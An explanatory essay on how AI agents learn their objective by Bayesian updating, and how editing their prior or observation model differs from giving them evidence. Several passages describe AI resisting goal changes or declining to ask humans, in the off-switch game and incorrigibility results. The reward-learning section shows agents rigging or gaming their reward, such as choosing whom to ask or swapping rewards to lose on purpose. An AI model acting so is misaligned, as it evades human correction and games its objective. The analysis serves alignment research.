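# Editing an Agent's Prior over Its Objective versus Giving It Evidence

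## How an agent learns what it is supposed to want

An agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective. Usually a programmer fixes the objective in advance as a function that gives every outcome a number, and the agent looks for the actions with the highest expected total. In an alternative design, the agent assigns probabilities to several candidate accounts of what people want from it, and revises those probabilities as it observes what people say and do. People can change what such an agent does by giving it new evidence, or by directly editing its probabilities and the assumptions it uses to interpret evidence. Both methods may initially produce the same probabilities, but the agent's later behaviour may differ depending on which was used.

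The open design answers an old worry about the fixed one, that an agent will resist changes to its goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early proposal for building safe AI, describes an agent with three goals whose programmers want to delete one. If the agent blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals; if it permits the change, its future self will pursue only two. The agent judges the change by its present goals, so it has reason to block it even without a survival instinct. Clark (2026) gives a recent version of the argument in *The Veto Variable*: if an agent treats its objective as settled, the human power to override it threatens that objective, almost whatever that objective is. Yudkowsky proposed that the agent instead treat its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which its current description only approximates. A programmer's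 correction then carries information about that outside thing, and the agent would lose this information by blocking the correction.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) formally defines the idea. The definition, quoted on LessWrong's *value learning* page, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. To score an action, the agent multiplies the action's value under each utility function by that function's probability and adds up the results.

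Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's reward. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Its aim is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. In one example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for a person whose relative preference for paperclips is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If the robot's average estimate of that number is near one half, it does best to make 50 of each, and it should switch to paperclips alone only once the estimate passes 5/9. Researchers now call such set-ups assistance games and still use them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete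 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the problem of shutting an AI down as a special case of an assistance game.

### Prior, observation and posterior

Suppose an agent has two objective hypotheses, or candidate accounts of what it is supposed to pursue. Hypothesis C is that people want care, and hypothesis S is that they want speed. Before anyone has spoken, the agent gives C a probability of 0.2 and S 0.8. These starting probabilities are its prior.

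At each step a person says either "slow down" or "go on". To learn from the remark, the agent needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each remark under each hypothesis. Let "slow down" have probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if S is true, with "go on" having the remaining probability in each case. These figures assume that people say what fits their wishes four times in five. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, citing a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that an agent can learn nothing about a person's reward function from the person's behaviour unless it assumes something about how that person errs. If the person said "slow down" mainly when they wanted speed, the same remark would be evidence for S.

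The posterior is the set of probabilities the agent holds after updating its prior on what it has heard. The quickest way to compute it is with odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* page says that posterior odds are prior odds times the relative likelihood of the observation. This relative likelihood, called the Bayes factor, is how many times more likely the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For "slow down" it is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 in favour of C. The prior odds of C to S are 1 to 4, so the odds are even after one "slow down" and 4 to 1 after a second.

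| What the person has said | Odds, C to S | Log odds (base 2) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | −2 | 0.20 |
| "Go on" | 1 to 16 | −4 | 0.06 |
| "Slow down" | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Slow down", then "go on" | 1 to 4 | −2 | 0.20 |
| "Slow down" twice | 4 to 1 | +2 | 0.80 |
| "Slow down" three times | 16 to 1 | +4 | 0.94 |

The log odds in the third column are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. On this scale multiplication becomes addition: every "slow down" adds 2 and every "go on" subtracts 2, wherever the agent happens to start. The prior sits on the same scale as the evidence. An agent that starts at 0.2 is in exactly the position of one that started at even odds and then heard a single "go on". (In probabilities this is harder to see, since the first "slow down" moves P(C) by 0.3 and the third by only 0.14, although both carry the same weight.)

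The table assumes that the remarks are independent given the objective. If the speaker tends to repeat their first remark, the second "slow down" should count for less than a factor of 4, and the observation model has to account for this repetition.

The same rule applies to other kinds of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* entry illustrates it with a medical test, where the prevalence of the disease is the prior and the accuracy of the test supplies the observation model. When the beliefs are about an objective, however, the probabilities determine what the agent tries to do. Suppose a fast manoeuvre is worth 10 if people want speed and −20 if they want care, while staying put is worth 0. The expected value of the manoeuvre is 10 − 30 × P(C). When P(C) is 0.2, the expected value is 4, and the agent goes ahead. After one "slow down", P(C) rises to 0.5 and the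 expected value falls to −5, so the agent stays put.

### What it means for evidence to be fallible

When the person in the example says "Slow down," the agent treats this as fallible evidence about the objective, not as an order it must follow. Other considerations can outweigh it, and the agent can remove it from the calculation if the source turns out to be bad.

The weight of a speaker's statement depends on how reliable the agent thinks the speaker is, and it can be very large. In an example from Yudkowsky, an AI is 90% sure that an action X is "Friendly", his word for what the AI ought to be aiming at. The AI expects its programmers to endorse a Friendly action 80% of the time and an unFriendly one 1% of the time. It expects them to condemn an unFriendly action 90% of the time and a Friendly one once in ten thousand times. An endorsement raises the AI's confidence that X is Friendly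 from 90% to 99.86%. A condemnation makes it 99.90% sure that X is unFriendly, because a Bayes factor of 9,000 outweighs prior odds of 9 to 1. Silence is also evidence. The programmers are more likely to speak up about unFriendly actions, so hearing nothing raises the probability that X is Friendly to about 95%.

When the speaker is less reliable, the agent's conclusion depends more on its prior. In the care and speed example, one "slow down" from such a speaker only brings the agent to an even split between the two.

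An agent withdraws evidence by revising its observation model. Suppose it has heard one "slow down" and raised P(C) to 0.5, then discovers that the voice was a recording that plays regardless of what people want. The words were equally likely under C and S, so their Bayes factor is 1 and P(C) returns to 0.2. If the agent instead comes to think there is an even chance that the speaker was choosing words at random, the factor falls from 4 to about 1.9 and P(C) falls to about 0.32. To make either correction, the agent must know which observation changed P(C) and by how much. Yudkowsky considered a more serious case, in which an AI catches its programmers in a deliberate lie. An honest mistake on one topic need not cast doubt on others, but a lie casts doubt on whatever else the AI believed on the programmers' word, especially the assurance that they could be trusted.

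*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, just as it would treat a bystander's remark, because a person produced both while trying to convey what they wanted. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, which the robot later encounters. The paper's observation model says that the better the behaviour a reward function produces in the environment the designer had in mind, judged by the designer's true standards, the more likely the designer is to write it. A parameter sets how skilled the robot takes the designer to be. In an approximate version of the method, this parameter can be read as the number of hypothetical demonstrations the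 robot learns from.

Alice's training environment had no lava, so the hypotheses that lava is terrible and that it is harmless predict the same written reward, and the Bayes factor between them is 1. The robot can learn a lot about grass from Alice's reward function, but its beliefs about lava stay at the prior. In the paper's gridworld tests, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence went around it. The second robot also needed its risk-averse planner, because knowing that lava might be bad does not by itself determine whether to avoid it.

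### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the objective doesn't affect an agent's behaviour if the agent can't learn more. An agent certain that the manoeuvre is worth 4 acts just like one that weighs possible values of 10 and −20 by their probabilities and gets an average of 4. The two agents behave differently when they can choose whether to let a person inform them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied that choice in its simplest form. A robot has a plan but is uncertain of its value to a human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off. A rational human presses the switch only if the plan is bad, so the press is evidence about the objective, and waiting prevents the harmful plans without losing the value of the good ones. The paper proves that a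 robot facing a rational human never does worse by waiting, and that it strictly prefers to wait if it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. With the fast manoeuvre and P(C) at 0.2, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the manoeuvre in the fifth of cases where it would do damage. The result assumes that robot and human share one payoff, that asking does not reduce it, that the decision comes up only once, and that the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. It also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this condition and found cases where an AI helping a perfectly rational person does best by sometimes not asking. The robot's own model must also be sound. Carey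 (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an error in the robot's prior or reward model can remove its incentive to obey.

People are not perfectly rational, so a human's decision to press the off switch is not always informative. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and a toddler's press would be little evidence of whether the car was doing it. For the general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a bell-shaped belief about the plan's value and a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. They found that the incentive to wait grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. If the switch trips at random, a press carries no information and waiting is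 never better than the best of the other two options. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the assumptions about the robot's belief and the human's errors were unrealistic, and set out to make the analysis fully game-theoretic.

The care and speed example shows the same trade-off. The person at the switch is as fallible as before, pressing it with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if S is true. When the robot's prior P(C) is 0.2, waiting is worth 5.6 and acting at once is worth 4, so the robot waits. When the prior is 0.05, waiting is worth 7.4 and acting at once is worth 8.5, so the robot acts without asking. The payoffs and the observation model are the same in both cases, but once the prior falls below one ninth, the robot no longer consults the person. The paper warns that an overconfident agent will be hard to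 correct, but also that an underconfident one will be of little use, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

### Changing the prior itself

The agent's doubt about what people tell it thus comes from its observation model, which allows for speakers being wrong, and its prior, which sets how much evidence it needs to change its mind. Suppose someone now edits the agent directly, changing P(C) from 0.2 to 0.5. Hearing "slow down" once would have produced the same figure, but nobody has spoken, so there is no remark whose reliability the agent could reconsider. In the cooperative game of paperclips and staples, the robot may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief, with no memory of how it got that belief. Since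 the agent uses its prior to decide how far to doubt evidence, this raises the question of what happens to that doubt when someone changes the prior itself.

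## Four ways to change what an agent believes about its objective

An agent that learns its objective from people has a prior, an observation model, a record of what people have said, and a current credence, which is the probability it now gives a hypothesis. If the agent works correctly, the prior, the observation model and the record together fix the credence. On the log-odds scale the relation is a sum:

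current log odds = prior log odds + total weight of the recorded messages

A message's weight is the logarithm of its Bayes factor, so in the care and speed example the prior contributes −2 and each remark adds or subtracts 2. Someone who wants to change the agent's belief can intervene at four points.

- Supplying an observation means sending the agent a message, which it records and weighs with the observation model it already has. The total weight gains a term.
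- Overwriting the current credence means writing a new number where the agent keeps P(C) and touching nothing else. The left side of the equation changes while the right side stays as it was, so the two sides no longer agree.
- Editing the prior means changing the probability the agent starts from before it counts any message. The credence follows when the agent redoes the sum.
- Editing the observation model means changing how likely the agent takes each message to be under each hypothesis. This changes the weight of every message that the agent reads with the new model.

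The agent can discount a supplied observation if it distrusts the speaker. With the two edits and the overwrite, the operator sets a number directly, so the agent's trust in the operator has no effect.

### One credence, four histories

Suppose an agent began with a prior of 0.2 and its P(C) is now 0.5. It may have heard one "slow down", or someone may have overwritten its credence with 0.5 or changed its prior to 0.5. Editing its observation model can also produce 0.5, but only if the agent has already heard something. For example, hearing "go on" would have lowered its P(C) to 0.06. If an operator then reversed the model, so that the agent expects people to say the opposite of what they want, the earlier "go on" would become evidence for care, and the agent would recompute P(C) as 0.5. In all four cases, the agent now forgoes the fast manoeuvre.

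Asking the agent what it believes may not help either. Rescorla argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that people can be mistaken about their own credences, and lists outside manipulation among the causes. An agent that has a separate belief about its own credence could still report 0.2 after someone had changed the credence it acts on.

The differences begin to appear in the joint probabilities, which cover each objective together with each thing the person might say first.

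| | C, "slow down" | C, "go on" | S, "slow down" | S, "go on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| After hearing "slow down" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After a prior edit to P(C) = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After an observation-model edit that makes both messages equally likely | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the agent hears "slow down", it rules out the cases in which the person said "go on" and scales up its credence in the rest. This is conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, which sets the new credences to the old ones conditional on the evidence. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls the rule rigid because it raises the evidence to probability 1 and preserves every probability conditional on it. For example, C and S were equally likely given "slow down" before the message came, and they still are. Schwarz, a philosopher,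 observes that conditionalization leaves no room for doubt about the evidence itself, so the agent can't doubt that the words arrived, though it can still doubt that the speaker meant them.

A prior edit preserves the observation model, so the probability of "slow down" is still 0.8 given C and 0.2 given S. An observation-model edit changes those conditional probabilities and leaves P(C) at 0.2. *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2014) describes this contrast in general terms. Under Jeffrey's rule, an agent adopts new probabilities for a set of exclusive hypotheses and keeps all its probabilities conditional on them. Under the "dual-Jeffrey" rule, it adopts new conditional probabilities and keeps the probabilities of the hypotheses. A third rule, named after Ernst Adams, changes only some of the conditional probabilities. If the agent also attended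 to tone of voice, Adams's rule could change how likely the words are under each objective without changing how likely each tone is given the words and the objective.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that all these rules follow from two requirements. The new beliefs must fit the input, and beliefs the input doesn't address must not change. These requirements are a useful standard for editing a prior. An edit meant to change only the prior fails this standard if it also changes how the agent interprets messages.

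Both edits in the table raise the agent's probability of hearing "slow down" from 0.32 to 0.5, so the two edits can't be distinguished by its prediction of the first message. They can be distinguished by how it responds to that message. After hearing "slow down", the agent with the edited prior updates its belief about the objective to 0.8, while the agent with the edited observation model stays at 0.2.

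### Writing an edit as if it were evidence

People sometimes change their minds for reasons they could not state as a definite observation. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who had applied for a lectureship at the London School of Economics. Terence Gorman telephoned him with the outcome, but Gorman had a thick accent and Suzumura was not a native English speaker. Suzumura had the impression that he had been offered the job, but he was so unsure that he called Amartya Sen to check. To treat Gorman's call as ordinary evidence, Suzumura would have needed prior probabilities for all the sounds he might have heard.

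The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule does without the sounds. It takes new probabilities for some hypotheses as given, for example 0.75 for an offer, and works out the rest. If the hypotheses are B₁, B₂ and so on, and their new probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, then for any other claim A

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B₁) × q₁ + P_old(A | B₂) × q₂ + …

For the agent with P(C) set to 0.5, the formula gives "slow down" a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, as in the table.

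Virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, instead takes the strength of the evidence as its input. Someone states a Bayes factor without specifying the evidence behind it, and the agent multiplies its odds by that factor, just as it would for a real message.

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method can give very different answers. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) considers a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% certain that it is positive. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of a positive result becomes 80%. The chance of disease is 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one, and weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 12%. Pearl's method treats the glimpse as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20 in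 favor of a positive result. Since the probability of a positive result was only 6% beforehand, the glimpse raises it to about 20%, which makes the chance of disease about 3%.

Jeffrey's rule takes a target probability as input, such as "make P(C) 0.5". Pearl's method takes the strength of the evidence, such as "count this as evidence four times as likely under C as under not-C". If the agent starts at 0.2, both instructions move it to 0.5. If it starts at 0.8, Jeffrey's rule lowers it to 0.5, while Pearl's method raises it to 0.94. Overwriting a credence therefore resembles Jeffrey's rule, since the operator sets the final value, and supplying an observation resembles Pearl's method, since the result depends on the agent's prior.

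Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analysed and unified the two methods, and Jacobs credits them with a way to translate each into the other. Dividing each hypothesis's new probability by its old one turns an edit into virtual evidence. Editing C from 0.2 to 0.5 gives 2.5 for C and 0.625 for S, a ratio of 4, which is the Bayes factor of one "slow down". The translation doesn't settle which method to use, and *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticises the reluctance in most earlier comparisons to say when each is appropriate. For an operator changing an agent, the choice depends on whether they want the agent to end up at a particular credence or move by a particular amount.

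A theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell generalizes this point, and *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) explains and extends the theorem. With finitely many possibilities, one can write a change of probabilities as conditioning on some proposition in a larger space exactly when the change raises no probability from zero. For the edit from 0.2 to 0.5, we can invent a proposition E that has probability 1 if C is true and 0.25 if S is true. Then P(E) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, P(C and E) = 0.2, and P(C | E) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

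E need not correspond to anything in the world. Huttegger warns that such propositions may be "mere mathematical artifacts", and notes that forgetting, manipulation and misinformation can change beliefs, as new evidence does. Having the form of learning is at best a necessary condition for a change to be learning. The same is true of passing the related test of whether the agent's present belief is an average of the beliefs it might come to hold. So neither the agent nor an onlooker can use the old and new values of P(C) alone to rule out that evidence caused the shift.

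An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take an update on evidence for a change made without any. Huttegger cites a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an engineer can see an automaton's probabilities shift but cannot read its machine language. The shift seems to the engineer to have no evidence behind it, but the automaton may be conditioning on definite propositions in its machine language.

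### Telling the changes apart

Two agents with the same belief can respond differently to later events if one reached it through evidence alone and the other partly through an edited prior. Suppose one agent has heard "slow down" twice and stands at 0.8. It then learns that one message was forged by someone whose choice of words had nothing to do with what people want, so it stops counting that message and falls to 0.5. A second agent, whose prior was edited to 0.5, also stands at 0.8 after hearing one genuine "slow down". It has no forged message to discount, so it stays at 0.8. If all the messages proved worthless, the first agent would return to 0.2 and the second to 0.5.

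Combining withdrawal with one further message distinguishes all four interventions. Every agent in the table below stores a record and recomputes its credence from that record whenever a message arrives or turns out to be worthless.

| How the agent reached P(C) = 0.5 | After one more "slow down" | After it then withdraws every message |
|---|---|---|
| It heard "slow down" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| An operator overwrote its credence | 0.5 | 0.2 |
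| An operator edited its prior | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It heard "go on", and an operator then reversed its observation model | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The kinds of change also differ in whether their order matters. Jacobs shows that updates by Pearl's method give the same result in any order, while updates by Jeffrey's rule in general do not. Two messages also lead to the same final credence in either order. But if an agent hears "slow down" and then has its credence set to 0.5, it ends at 0.5. If its credence is set to 0.5 before the message and it carries that credence forward, it ends at 0.8. Editing the prior to 0.5 leads to 0.8 in either order, provided the agent recomputes its credence.

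### Stored records and ultimate priors

Some agents keep only a running credence instead of recomputing it. They multiply their current odds by the Bayes factor of each new message, then discard the message. The robot in the cooperative paperclip game can play optimally this way. For such an agent, the prior is the credence it holds when the next message arrives, so editing the prior is the same as overwriting the credence. If P(C) is set to 0.5, one "slow down" message then raises it to 0.8.

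If an agent recomputes its credence from its prior and the messages it has received, an edit to the prior survives every recomputation, but an overwritten credence lasts only until the next one. When "slow down" arrives, the agent starts from its prior of 0.2, counts one message and arrives at 0.5, as it would have without the overwrite.

Provenance, the agent's record of where a belief came from, also protects it from false withdrawals. Suppose an operator edits an agent's prior to 0.5, one genuine "slow down" raises it to 0.8, and someone then falsely tells the agent that an earlier "slow down" was forged. An agent that stores only its current credence can divide its odds by 4 and return to 0.5, but it cannot check whether it ever counted such a message. An agent with a record can see that it has received only one message and that it was genuine, so it stays at 0.8.

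Philosophers have debated the same choice for human believers. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* contrasts ordinary conditionalization, which updates a person's earlier credences, with a rule that always goes back to an "ur-prior". Under that rule, a person's credences should always equal the ur-prior conditional on their current evidence.

An ur-prior, or ultimate prior, gives the probabilities suited to an agent before it has any evidence. Schwarz explains in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* that the ultimate prior matters, even though nobody is ever in that position, because it also determines what an agent should conclude from its evidence at every later time. With a strange enough ultimate prior, everything a reader has seen about the 2008 American election would strongly indicate that John McCain won.

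An ur-prior therefore covers the whole first row of the table of joint probabilities, which includes both the prior over objectives and how likely each message is under each objective. Prior edits and observation-model edits both change the ur-prior, but overwriting the current credence does not.

In one of Meacham's main cases, a person updates wrongly on one piece of evidence and then receives another. If they update from their latest credences, they carry the mistake forward, but if they return to their ur-prior, they remove it. An agent that recomputes its credences from its ur-prior would likewise treat an overwritten credence as an error and remove it. This is useful if a hardware fault changed the credence, but it would also undo a change that an operator made on purpose.

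What an ur-prior is remains in dispute, and the answer affects whether anyone can edit one. Meacham separates three accounts:

- The ur-prior may be the agent's initial credences. These are a fact about its past, so an operator today can alter only the stored copy.
- It may be any single function that fits the agent's credences and evidence at all times. An agent that had no evidence yesterday and gave C 0.2, and that still has none today and gives C 0.5, fits no such function. On this account a prior edit leaves the agent without an ur-prior.
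- It may represent the agent's evidential standards, roughly what the agent finds plausible apart from any evidence. Standards depend on the agent's state at the time, so they can change.

Only the account based on evidential standards lets an agent acquire a new ur-prior and still follow the rule. Meacham grants that this account leaves open how standards should change. One might reply that no rules govern such changes, or that a fuller theory would supply the rules.

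### How far an observation-model edit reaches

Moving the prior from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 2 to the log odds whatever the agent has heard, but the effect of an observation-model edit depends on the messages. Suppose an operator makes the agent trust people more, so that each message carries a Bayes factor of 16 instead of 4. An agent that has heard three "slow down" messages goes from log odds of +4 to +10 when it recomputes. If it has heard one message of each kind, it stays at −2 because the two messages still cancel. If it has heard nothing, its credence doesn't change until it receives a message.

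The opposite edit makes each message as likely under C as under S, so the agent learns nothing from "slow down" or "go on" from then on. If the agent has a record of two earlier "slow down" messages and recomputes its credence from them, it will fall from 0.8 to 0.2, since the edit cancels those messages too. If it stores only its current credence, it stays at 0.8, and neither message can change it. Enough later messages can outweigh an edit to the prior, but they can't outweigh this edit because it gives every message zero weight.

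An agent can also revise its observation model because of something it has learned, such as that a message was forged. In a fuller model, the speaker's reliability is a hypothesis that the agent updates by conditionalization. Here, a change counts as an observation-model edit only if no observation prompted it.

### Hard cases

If an operator erases one of the agent's two "slow down" records and the agent recomputes, P(C) falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the same drop as when it discovers a forgery. But deletion gives the agent no new information, unlike the discovery of a forgery, after which it still remembers the message. While the record existed, the agent assigned zero probability to the person having said "go on" on that occasion. Deletion makes that probability positive, which the Diaconis–Zabell theorem rules out as an effect of evidence, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.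 P(C) alone is not enough to detect this, since evidence could also lower it from 0.8 to 0.5. Deletion is best classed as a change to the record, the reverse of supplying an observation, because it changes neither the prior nor the observation model.

It also matters where the designer stored the evidence. Meacham imagines a robot that is first switched on with some evidence already in its memory banks and later loses that evidence. If the robot's ur-prior is its initial credences, these already include the evidence, so wiping the memory doesn't change what the robot should believe. A designer who builds a message into an agent's starting probabilities, without recording it as a message, has in effect edited the agent's prior in a way the agent cannot later undo.

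A forged message is a supplied observation, even if the forger's only aim is to move P(C) to 0.5. The agent interprets it through its observation model, keeps it in the record and can retract it later. Often the agent will only suspect that a message is forged. *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (2010) reserves the term "virtual evidence" for doubt about whether a reported observation is accurate, and uses "soft evidence" for uncertainty about an event that one observes. Suppose the agent has heard "slow down" twice and thinks there is an even chance that one of the messages came from someone choosing words at random. P(C) is then 0.65, halfway between 0.8, its value if the agent fully trusts both messages, and 0.5, its value if the forgery is proven.

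To add a hypothesis, an operator has to edit both the prior and the likelihoods. Suppose the operator tells the agent to consider Q, that people want quiet. C and S already share all the probability, so nothing the agent hears can give Q any. The operator has to take some from C and S, for instance by giving Q a prior of 0.1 and reducing C to 0.18 and S to 0.72, which keeps their ratio. The agent also needs to know how likely each message is if Q is true. If each has probability 0.5, an agent that has heard two "slow down" messages and recomputes ends with probabilities of about 0.68 for C, 0.17 for S and 0.15 for Q. Q rises above its prior because it made the messages more likely than S did. An agent with a running credence can only insert Q at 0.1, so the messages it has already heard don't affect Q's probability. Meacham describes the same difficulty for a scientist who learns of a new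 theory. Conditionalization keeps the theory's probability at zero forever, while evidential standards can change to accommodate it.

An operator may also tell the agent, "Your prior was badly chosen." This remark is an observation, although it sounds like a prior edit. The agent must estimate how likely the operator would be to say it if people wanted care, and if they wanted speed. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05, because an operator who knew that people wanted care would be more likely to object to a prior that favours speed. The Bayes factor is then 6, and P(C) rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The prior is still 0.2, and the agent can return to it if the operator turns out to be an impostor. But the agent, or an operator trying to help, might also rewrite the prior to 0.6 and leave the remark in the record. The agent would then count the remark twice the next time it recomputes, and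 arrive at 0.9 instead of 0.6.

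## What a fixed prior guarantees about learning

An agent that keeps the same prior and observation model, and changes its mind only by conditionalizing on what it hears, cannot expect the next message to push its credence in a particular direction. In the care and speed example, P(C) starts at 0.2. The agent gives "slow down" a probability of 0.32, and hearing it would raise P(C) to 0.5. It gives "go on" a probability of 0.68, and hearing that would lower P(C) to about 0.06. Weighting each possible credence by its probability gives

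0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.06 ≈ 0.2

which is where the agent began. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: the expected posterior must equal the prior. The proof is short. P(C) is the probability that C is true and the person says "slow down", 0.16, plus the probability that C is true and the person says "go on", 0.04. Each of these equals the probability of the message times the posterior it leads to.

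In Yudkowsky's example, accusers took a woman's fleeing as proof of witchcraft and her staying as proof that the devil had detained her. If both outcomes raise the probability of guilt, the average of the resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is higher than the prior, which the rule forbids. LessWrong's page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the sizes of the changes must also balance under this weighting. "Slow down" would shift the agent's belief by 0.30 and "go on" by only 0.14, but "go on" is about twice as likely.

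The agent can still expect to get closer to the truth. If people want care, its average credence in C after one message is 0.41, and if they want speed, it is 0.15. Weighted by the agent's own probabilities for the two cases, these average to 0.2. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, works through a case with two equally probable models. The true model's expected posterior is 0.60, and each model's expected gain when it is true equals its expected loss when the other is true.

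### Foreseen edits and the average

Suppose the agent is certain that an operator will set its prior to 0.5 at noon, whatever people want, and that it will hear nothing before then. Its present credence is 0.2 and its expected credence at noon is 0.5, so the edit breaks the rule. No message could have this effect, because a message that is certain to arrive is equally likely under C and S and so leaves the agent's credence unchanged.

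The rule holds again after noon. The edited agent gives each message a probability of 0.5 and expects its credence to end at 0.8 or 0.2, which average 0.5. The violation appears only when we compare credences from before and after the edit.

An edit can also leave the agent's expected credence unchanged. Suppose the operator will toss a fair coin and set the prior to 0.1 or 0.3. The expected credence is 0.2, as the rule requires, but the toss doesn't depend on what people want, so an agent that ends up at 0.3 has learned nothing about the objective. Leaving the expected credence unchanged is therefore necessary for learning, but not sufficient.

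Whether the operator gives the agent evidence or edits its prior affects how well the agent does. With a prior of 0.2, as in the off-switch game, acting at once has an expected value of 4, and hearing one genuine message first raises it to 5.6. Suppose the operator instead flips a coin to set the prior to 0.05 or 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but at 0.35 the agent forgoes the manoeuvre. Judged by its original prior, the agent gives up something worth 4 half the time for no reason, so the expected value falls to 2.

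### Agents that can steer their own learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction for agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. Such an agent's actions affect what it observes, so it may be able to steer what it learns. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives a probability to each reward function, R, given the agent's complete history of actions and observations.

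A process is *uninfluenceable* if the history matters only as evidence about the environment. The environment settles which reward function is right, or at least how probable each one is, and the agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in:

P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

Being *unriggable* is a weaker condition. For each complete history, the learning process assigns probabilities to the reward functions, and these probabilities define a weighted average of the functions. The process is unriggable if the agent's expectation of this average is the same whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and colleagues note that the expected reward function is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value whichever action the agent takes. This is conservation of expected evidence for reward functions,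 accounting for the agent's choice of action.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts that parent's answer. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy, giving a reward of 10 where the doctor reward function gives 1. The child always follows the same rule, but its properties depend on the child's prior over what the parents would say.

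- **The parents agree.** The child gives even odds to both saying "banker" and both saying "doctor". The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- **All four combinations of answers are equally likely.** The process is unriggable, since the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of banker while this world is still possible, so banker must be right in it. If the father says "doctor", the same reasoning makes doctor right in it. No fact about that world can satisfy both.
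- **The mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking her is worse by either standard.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent follows the child's rule and treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it has asked someone. A "counterfactual" agent assumes the right career is the one the mother would name if asked. They score both agents by the counterfactual agent's standard, which they treat as correct.

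| What the agent expects of the parents | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Actual value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
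| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict the answer, but its rule counts only answers it has received. By not asking, it keeps even odds on banker and collects the larger reward. When the mother would say "banker", it goes to ask her even though it already knows her answer.

A chess example shows how an agent can still manipulate its reward function under the weaker condition. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward function is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Either way there is an even chance that it ends up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent's best choice is to swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than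 winning.

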